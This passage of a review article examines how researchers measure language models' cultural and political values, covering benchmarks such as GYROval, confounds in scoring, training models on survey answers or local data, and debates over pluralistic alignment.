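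Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, tried to make the questions more realistic. They collected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, Reddit users or the advice columnist Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. Then 681 people rated how similar some of the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values. About 46 people rated each reply. If people who valued tradition tended to identify with a reply, the researchers used that reply to measure tradition, so nobody had to guess which value it expressed. When they checked samples from two earlier datasets in the same way, they could confirm only 5% of the labels in one and 10% in the other.

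The 44 models tested mostly gave high scores to benevolence, security and self-direction, and low scores to power, achievement and tradition. Segerer's three models had also favoured benevolence, so that result does not depend on the abstract wording of the original questionnaire. However, the criterion for selecting replies was fairly loose. Of the 5,200 combinations of a reply and a value, 549 had a correlation stronger than 0.3. With 46 raters per reply, about 220 would pass that threshold by chance alone. The models also rated other people's opinions, still without writing their own.

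In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people read each version and each wrote down its moral, for a total of 588 morals. Seven models did the same, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the country. A story can have several reasonable morals. The moral of Aesop's fable of the ant who refuses to feed the grasshopper could be that hard work is rewarded, or that those who have food should share it.

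GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals for stories that were similar to those written by humans, and people liked them. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than the human ones and drew on a narrower set of values. For an Egyptian novel, GPT-4o wrote in both Arabic and Czech that seeking truth and freedom takes courage. An Italian reader thought the novel's moral was that passions give life its meaning.

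The missing variety may be more individual than cultural. Morals written by people with different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, on a measure where identical morals score 1, and those by people who shared a language were only 0.01 more similar. The researchers replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's, which could have exaggerated the difference between people and models. The main results held when they put these morals back.

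### Names and phrasing that look like culture

Free text needs scoring, and a scoring program can easily measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 89,253 outputs from 12 models, including stories and news articles about 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. They extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, croissants and "Grandma Li". Another model then rated each marker's relevance to the English-, French- and Chinese-speaking worlds from 1 to 7. On average, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the language of the text than for the other two. One interpretation is that the models adapt their stories to each culture.

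The researchers then trained a simple program to guess the original language from a marker alone:

| Version of the marker | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names replaced by a placeholder | 55.8% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

When the researchers removed the original wording and the names, accuracy above chance fell by about two thirds. Some of what they removed was real cultural content, since a name like "Beijing" tells the reader where a story takes place. But a story set in Beijing can express the same values as one set in Boston, so a test that counts such markers measures local detail more than values.

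The same team found a similar problem when comparing how the texts described men and women. They trained a program to distinguish stories about women from stories about men, then deleted names and openly gendered words. The program's score fell from almost 1 to 0.63 in English and 0.67 in Chinese but stayed at 0.99 in French, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The French score probably stayed high because French adjectives and nouns often show a person's gender, not because French stories contain far more gender stereotypes.

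Feng and colleagues found markers in only 6.6% of the stories and articles, and they translated the markers rather than whole texts, so the exact percentages may not apply to other tests. But any study that compares texts in different languages could have the same problem.

### Countries without a single view

A national average may describe few of a country's people. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, tested models with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for finding out whether a group shares a set of answers. It works as follows:

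1. Calculate how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlate over a set of questions.
2. Find the one pattern that explains as much of this agreement as possible. The share it explains shows how strong the consensus is.
3. Give each respondent a weight *c*, from 0 to 1, for how closely they follow the pattern.
4. Calculate the group's answer to each question as Σ(*c* × answer) / Σ*c*.

Suppose three people with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 answer 4, 4 and 1 on a four-point question. The group's answer is (3.6 + 3.2 + 0.3)/2.0 = 3.55, which rounds to 4, while the ordinary average is 3.

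The researchers applied the method to World Values Survey respondents in ten countries, and separately to ten models that answered as people from those countries, with six prompts each. Five of the countries, such as Japan and Germany, have little ethnic diversity. The other five, such as Malaysia and the United States, have much more. "Extra consensus" in this table is the strength of the models' consensus minus that of the people:

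| Topic | Matching answers, less diverse | Matching answers, more diverse | Extra consensus, less diverse | Extra consensus, more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Security | 37% | 77% | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Political culture and regimes | 49% | 24% | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.31 | −0.03 |

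On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the typical answer but agreed with one another more than people did. Political culture, the topic closest to political priorities, includes questions such as whether obeying rulers is essential to democracy. On these questions, the models missed most of the typical answers but still agreed with one another more than people did. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they represent a country accurately.

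The extra consensus may be somewhat overstated, because six similar prompts to one model are not six independent respondents. There is also little sign that ethnic diversity matters. After correction for testing 12 topics, the two groups of countries differed reliably only in how strong the consensus was on happiness and well-being. The sample questions on that topic are about how often a family went without food or medicine, which has more to do with living conditions than with values.

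Averages also don't show how opinions go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions, across respondents for each country and across repeated runs for each model. The distance between two human populations' sets of correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral, with the settings that came closest to Americans' average answers, was 1.62 from the Americans, and its answers were more strongly correlated than theirs. Each run put all the questions in one conversation, so the model may have kept its later answers consistent with earlier ones.

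Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In European Social Survey data, left-wing people score 0.03 points higher on hedonism than right-wing people. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o play people from both groups, the gap was 0.74 points.

### GYROval: do models keep their rank?

GYROval, released in September 2026, avoids some of these problems by comparing models with one another instead of with countries. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two legitimate choices and no correct answer. For example, a teenager might have to choose between her family's plan for her education and her own. There are two axes, one running from obedient to emancipative values and the other from sacred to secular. A model's score is the share of its choices that are emancipative or secular.

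The scenarios cover every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight narrower values. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges what somebody else did. Twenty models answered each scenario in English at least 30 times. Eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are).

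To see whether models kept their rank, the researchers used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the order is always the same. Without ties,

*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)],

where *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number of rankings, and *S* is the sum of squared distances between each model's total of ranks and the average total. Suppose three models have these ranks:

| Model | Advising | Acting | Judging | Total |
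|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The average total is 6, so *S* = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and *W* = 12 × 14 / (9 × 24) = 0.78. Random rankings would give 1/*m* on average, or 0.33 here. With only two rankings, chance alone gives 0.50, so a high *W* is less impressive. *GYROval* reports these results:

| What changed | *W*, obedient–emancipative | *W*, sacred–secular | Chance |
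|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Language | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Role | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Theme | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All eight figures are clearly above chance, but only the top and bottom of the ranking were stable across roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, and GPT-5 and Sonar Pro were always in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. In the middle, T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis depending on its role, and gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the secular axis.

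The scores moved much more than the order. On average, 80% of choices were emancipative or secular when models judged somebody else's behaviour, but only 57% when they acted as agents. Some of this gap may come from the scenarios, which differed by role. But the shift also varied greatly between models. On the emancipative axis, it was 7 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and 46 for GigaChat 2 Max. A model's advice may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent.

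Using Russian changed the scores by only 3 to 4 points on average. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which used brief questions about attitudes, changing the language often mattered more than changing the model. The researchers think the newer study's detailed scenarios explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and measured different values.

How stable the rankings are also depends on which models researchers include. Trhlik and colleagues found an average *W* of 0.66 for emotions and personality traits in models' writing, and concluded that rankings did not carry over reliably between settings. Their models were typically only 0.3 percentage points apart, so tiny changes could reorder them. GYROval's models, by contrast, ranged from 55% to 84%.

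GYROval still has two of the faults that Khan and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues had identified. It uses only one form of prompt, and it never reverses the options in the main test. The emancipative or secular choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model with no preference between the values that picks the second option 60% of the time would therefore score about 0.58 (0.915 × 0.6 + 0.085 × 0.4) instead of 0.50. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers no longer have its details. They also collected no human answers, so GYROval can show that one model is more secular than another but not which country either resembles.

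### What a sound evaluation should report

- the exact prompts, option orders and answer formats, and how much the results changed between them
- how many times each model answered, whether it sampled its answers, and how often it refused
- how the researchers checked their translations
- people's answers to the same questions, including how much they disagree within each country
- what the model writes or decides on the same issues when nobody offers it a list of options
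- for scored text, the results after translation into one language and with names removed

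## Adapting a model to a society's values

Developers who want a model to suit a particular society can choose its pretraining text, train it further on survey answers, or write training examples from local material. These methods change the model itself, whereas naming a country in the prompt affects only one conversation and can lead the model to treat the user as a typical citizen. Researchers have reported uneven gains from survey answers and local material, but survey training can also remove most of the variety from a model's answers. People also disagree about whether models should match local values at all.

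### Choosing the text: TildeOpen

TildeOpen is a base model with 30 billion parameters that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, explain how they tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of its pretraining text, which they believe no developer had done before. They worked in two steps:

1. In every language, they removed websites that appeared on lists of banned or unreliable sources, including sites under EU sanctions.
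2. In Russian only, a program sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by the words they contained. The team deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people.

The second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents. EU law required the team to exclude the sanctioned sites, but the team chose to delete whole topics, mainly because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people can publish about LGBT rights. Russian web pages on these subjects therefore reflect what the law permits more than what Russians agree on. The team also points to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data.

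There is a good case for filtering by more than a list of websites, since Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese official wording outside known government and news sites. But deleting by topic is crude, because an exile's essay against the war and a ministry's statement in favour of it share many keywords, and the filter would probably remove both. The team acknowledges that the filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

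Filtering only Russian is also a political judgement. The team says that people writing in the other languages can and do express a range of views on these subjects, but that claim is easier to defend for Danish than for Turkish. Because the model has seen less Russian text about the war, more of its knowledge of the war probably comes from text in other languages.

Nobody has measured whether the filter changed the model's answers. Training a second model without the filter would have cost too much, and the team did not test for political bias. The team warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. TildeOpen does write better Latvian than its rivals, with fewer than one mistake per 100 words compared with almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. But the team attributes such gains to how it balanced the languages. A cheaper test would be to continue pretraining two copies of a small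 model, one with the deleted documents and one without, much as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese news.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do this with survey answers. The researchers took 50 World Values Survey questions, had GPT-4 reword each one about ten times, and trained GPT-3.5 on the questions together with a typical answer from each of nine "cultures". They defined the cultures by language and used the average of answers from Jordan and Iraq for Arabic culture. The Arabic model learned to answer "strongly agree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women, and the English model learned to answer "disagree". Some rewordings changed a question's meaning, such as one that turned the goal of making one's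 parents proud into bringing them "vanity".

The trained models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5, but nearly all the tests were about detecting offensive language, hate speech and similar content. The improvement may help a company moderate posts, but it doesn't show that the models rank political goals as people in those countries do. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that survey answers lack the context a model needs to apply values in other tasks, and that training on them can blur the differences between cultures.

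In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct models only for the groups they matched worst. They defined 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, using Slovaks in place of Poles because the survey wave had no Polish data. Each model answered "How important is God in your life?" 100 times as a member of each group, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained each model on the most common answers that its five worst-matched groups gave to non-religious questions. The training used about 1,000 to 1,200 examples and took less than 15 minutes.

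The table shows how the distance from real respondents changed, so a minus sign means a closer match:

| Group | Bielik (Polish), trained on American answers | Qwen3-4B (Chinese), trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

After training, Bielik matched all five of its target groups more closely. For example, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education answered 10, while Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time before training. Training reduced the distance between their answers and Bielik's from 0.365 to 0.289. But the five groups it matched worst were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards. The average over all groups outside the target set showed no significant change, so it would not have revealed this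 shift.

The researchers conclude that Bielik learned something general about these Americans, since none of its training questions were about religion. A simpler possible explanation is that training pushed both models towards higher numbers, which would worsen the match with Chinese respondents whatever the models had learned about culture. Qwen's answers for older Chinese men also moved up the scale, even though it had trained on Chinese answers and 52% of Chinese respondents had answered 1. Training a copy on answers from random countries would help to test this explanation. The study also used only one test question, in one wording.

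### Building from local material: LKValues

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, created training data specifically for Sri Lanka:

1. They asked 205 online volunteers about 51 possible values, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed.
2. GPT-5-Mini searched about 73,000 Sri Lankan news reports for situations that illustrated a value.
3. It turned these into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how the situation supports a Sri Lankan value. Google Translate produced Sinhala versions.
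4. The researchers trained three models on this material and 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

To test the models, they wrote 1,000 questions with two possible responses, and asked whether one, both or neither was justifiable. In one, a colleague is spreading false rumours about you, and you can either spread a rumour in return or talk to them privately. These are the results over both languages:

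| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Unusable before | Unusable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.0% | 86.3% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.5% | 73.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.4% | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Much of the improvement came from following the answer format more often. Qwen3.5-9B's overall accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.6% as its share of usable answers rose from 86.2% to 98.8%, but about 75% of its usable answers were right both before and after training. For Qwen3.5-4B, that figure rose from about 75% to 86%. The researchers report no version trained only on the general Sinhala instructions, so practice with Sinhala and with instructions could explain part of this gain. They suspect that Aya needed different training settings.

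The test may also measure little that is distinctive about Sri Lankan values. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% without this training, and few people anywhere would recommend spreading a rumour in return.

The list of values is the study's weakest part when it comes to political priorities. Only 8% of respondents endorsed the survey's measure of opposition to corruption, 11% endorsed democracy and 43% political freedom, so all three were left off the list. These figures are hard to take at face value in a country where mass protests forced out a president in 2022. Muthugala and colleagues noticed that many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked directly but supported it when a situation was described to them, so the wording probably mattered. The keywords used to label the news still included political freedom, so it is unclear how far the survey determined the training data.

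Every explanation in the training data also presents the situation as supporting a value. In one example, a university calls in the police to deal with a student siege, and the explanation approvingly describes this as respect for authority. Such examples do not train a model to weigh authority against the freedom to protest, the kind of choice that reveals a political priority. Minorities had little influence on the list because 162 of the 205 respondents were Sinhalese. None of the training or test material was in Tamil.

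### A closer match with less variety

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested how survey training affects the variety of a model's answers. They trained six models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions as other respondents from those countries, using prompts that gave details such as each person's age, sex and education. The researchers scored the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered options, they subtracted the gap between the answers from one, as Wightman and colleagues did, but measured the gap as a share of the largest possible one. For other questions, identical answers scored 1 and different answers scored 0. The match is the average similarity between a model's answer and the real respondent's. Variety is one minus the average similarity between a model's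 answers for people from different countries. Both are reported on a scale of 0 to 100.

The match improved in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but variety fell sharply:

| | People | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety between countries | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Different answers per question | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 |
| Share giving the most common human answer | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |

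After training, most models gave the same answer for nearly every respondent, and often it was not the most common human answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" for everybody.

A score can hide this loss. Take again a population in which half answer 1 out of 10 and half answer 10, and three models that know nothing about which half a person belongs to:

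| Model's answers | Gap between means | Average similarity to a person | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6, equally often | 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Always 10 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 10, equally often | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The model that answers 5 or 6 has the right mean but represents nobody. Average similarity doesn't distinguish between the three models. Only the Wasserstein distance shows that the last model reproduces the population's distribution of answers.

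A developer who chooses a model by average similarity to people's answers may even pick one that ignores the minority. If 60% of people answer 10 and 40% answer 1, a model that always answers 10 has an average similarity of 0.60, while one that reproduces the split scores only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

The study probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer. A model that had learned the 60–40 split perfectly would still have printed 10 every time. Sampling its answers would have revealed the other 40%. This setting can't explain the result on trust, though, because a model that had learned the shares for that question would have printed "somewhat".

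Zhang and colleagues also warn that training harms minorities, but their evidence is mixed. For the Nigerian group that models matched worst, training on all 14 countries improved the match in three models and reduced it in the other three, in one of them by only 0.4%. When the researchers left American and Australian answers out of the training data, the match fell in all six models.

### Three kinds of pluralism

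These problems raise the question of what a model should do when people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three possible aims. Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban a peaceful march that would block traffic, in a country where 70% of people would ban it:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model sets out all the reasonable views, here the case for a ban and the case against. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
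- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can answer from a particular viewpoint on request, such as that of a civil-liberties campaigner.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over many conversations, the model supports the ban 70% of the time and opposes it 30% of the time.

Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It would be an odd way to advise people, because chance would determine which opinion each user got. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats matching a culture as a form of steerable pluralism, with the culture as the requested viewpoint.

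### Should a model follow the user's society?

Supporters of matching can point out that every model has default values, and that most models' defaults resemble the values of rich Western countries. A company that leaves its model unchanged for users in Jordan or Nigeria is therefore also making a choice for them. Sorensen and colleagues add that if a model is trained so heavily towards one outlook that it can't adopt another, it is of little use to people who don't share that outlook.

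The main objection is that a user may not share their society's most common values. A model that put order first for every Nigerian, because that is the most common first choice in Nigeria, would be wrong about most of them. Minorities would do worst, because the model would apply the majority's view in every conversation. A supporter could reply that the model should give more weight to what users say about themselves than to their nationality. That would help, but the model would then be adapting to the person rather than the society.

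It is also unclear which views a model should match when the state has shaped public opinion. This problem led Tilde's team to delete Russian text. But schools, laws and media shape opinion everywhere. Many East Germans still wanted the state to provide security long after reunification, and it would be strange to tell them that this was not their own view. A more workable test is whether people could have said the opposite without punishment. By that standard, East Germans' survey answers from 1997 are good evidence of what they wanted, but Russian web pages about the war are poor evidence of what Russians think.

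### Should it keep the same principles everywhere?

The best argument for common principles is that they can protect people whom a local majority might harm. If a gay man in Lagos asks how to stay safe, a model that has adopted the attitudes of most Nigerians to homosexuality may not help him. Distributional pluralism makes this problem worse, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, because the more people hold a harmful view, the more often the model repeats it.

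Somebody has to choose the principles, and developers may choose those of their own society. Defending its filter, Tilde's team notes that EU law protects people from discrimination over their sexual orientation. This applies a European standard to Russian text, even if many Europeans would find the argument convincing. Governments also present disputed choices as common ground, as China does with "socialist core values" and the United States with its order against "ideological dogmas".

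Broad principles also don't settle most political questions. More than 90% of the Sri Lankan respondents endorsed family, politeness and respect for elders, and people in many other countries probably would too. Marta and Idris both valued security but wanted to spend the city's money differently. A short list of protections, such as refusing to help anyone persecute a minority, is therefore much easier to defend across societies than a common ranking of order, equality and free speech.

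### Should it present the range of views?

If a model sets out the main views, it doesn't need to guess the user's culture, minority opinions are included, and users can decide for themselves. Anthropic's stated aim of political even-handedness is close to this. Researchers have also tried to train models directly to present a range of views. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier system called Modular Pluralism combined the answers of several models, each representing a different community. The 2026 paper instead trains one small model to present the range of views by itself.

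Someone still has to decide which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. The second test depends on the population chosen. A view on women's work or religious law could have wide support in one country and almost none in another, so a worldwide threshold and a national one would include different views.

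False balance is also a risk. If the evidence clearly shows that an election was fair, giving equal space to the claim that it was rigged misleads the reader. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that models were bad at this. Models may also present the sides unevenly, as Amayuelas and colleagues found on immigration, gender and climate change. Some tasks don't allow a list of answers at all. For example, a model that moderates a forum has to either keep a post or delete it.

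*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgements should count when researchers evaluate it, two choices that this debate often mixes up. Those judgements could come from a whole population, a country or a smaller group. The survey identifies presenting the range of views within a particular group as one opportunity for research. A Sri Lankan who asked about police and student protests would then see the arguments that Sri Lankans, including Tamil speakers, make on each side, instead of a single "Sri Lankan" answer or a debate from abroad. To build such a model, developers would need evidence from people who could speak freely, and from far more than 205 online volunteers.
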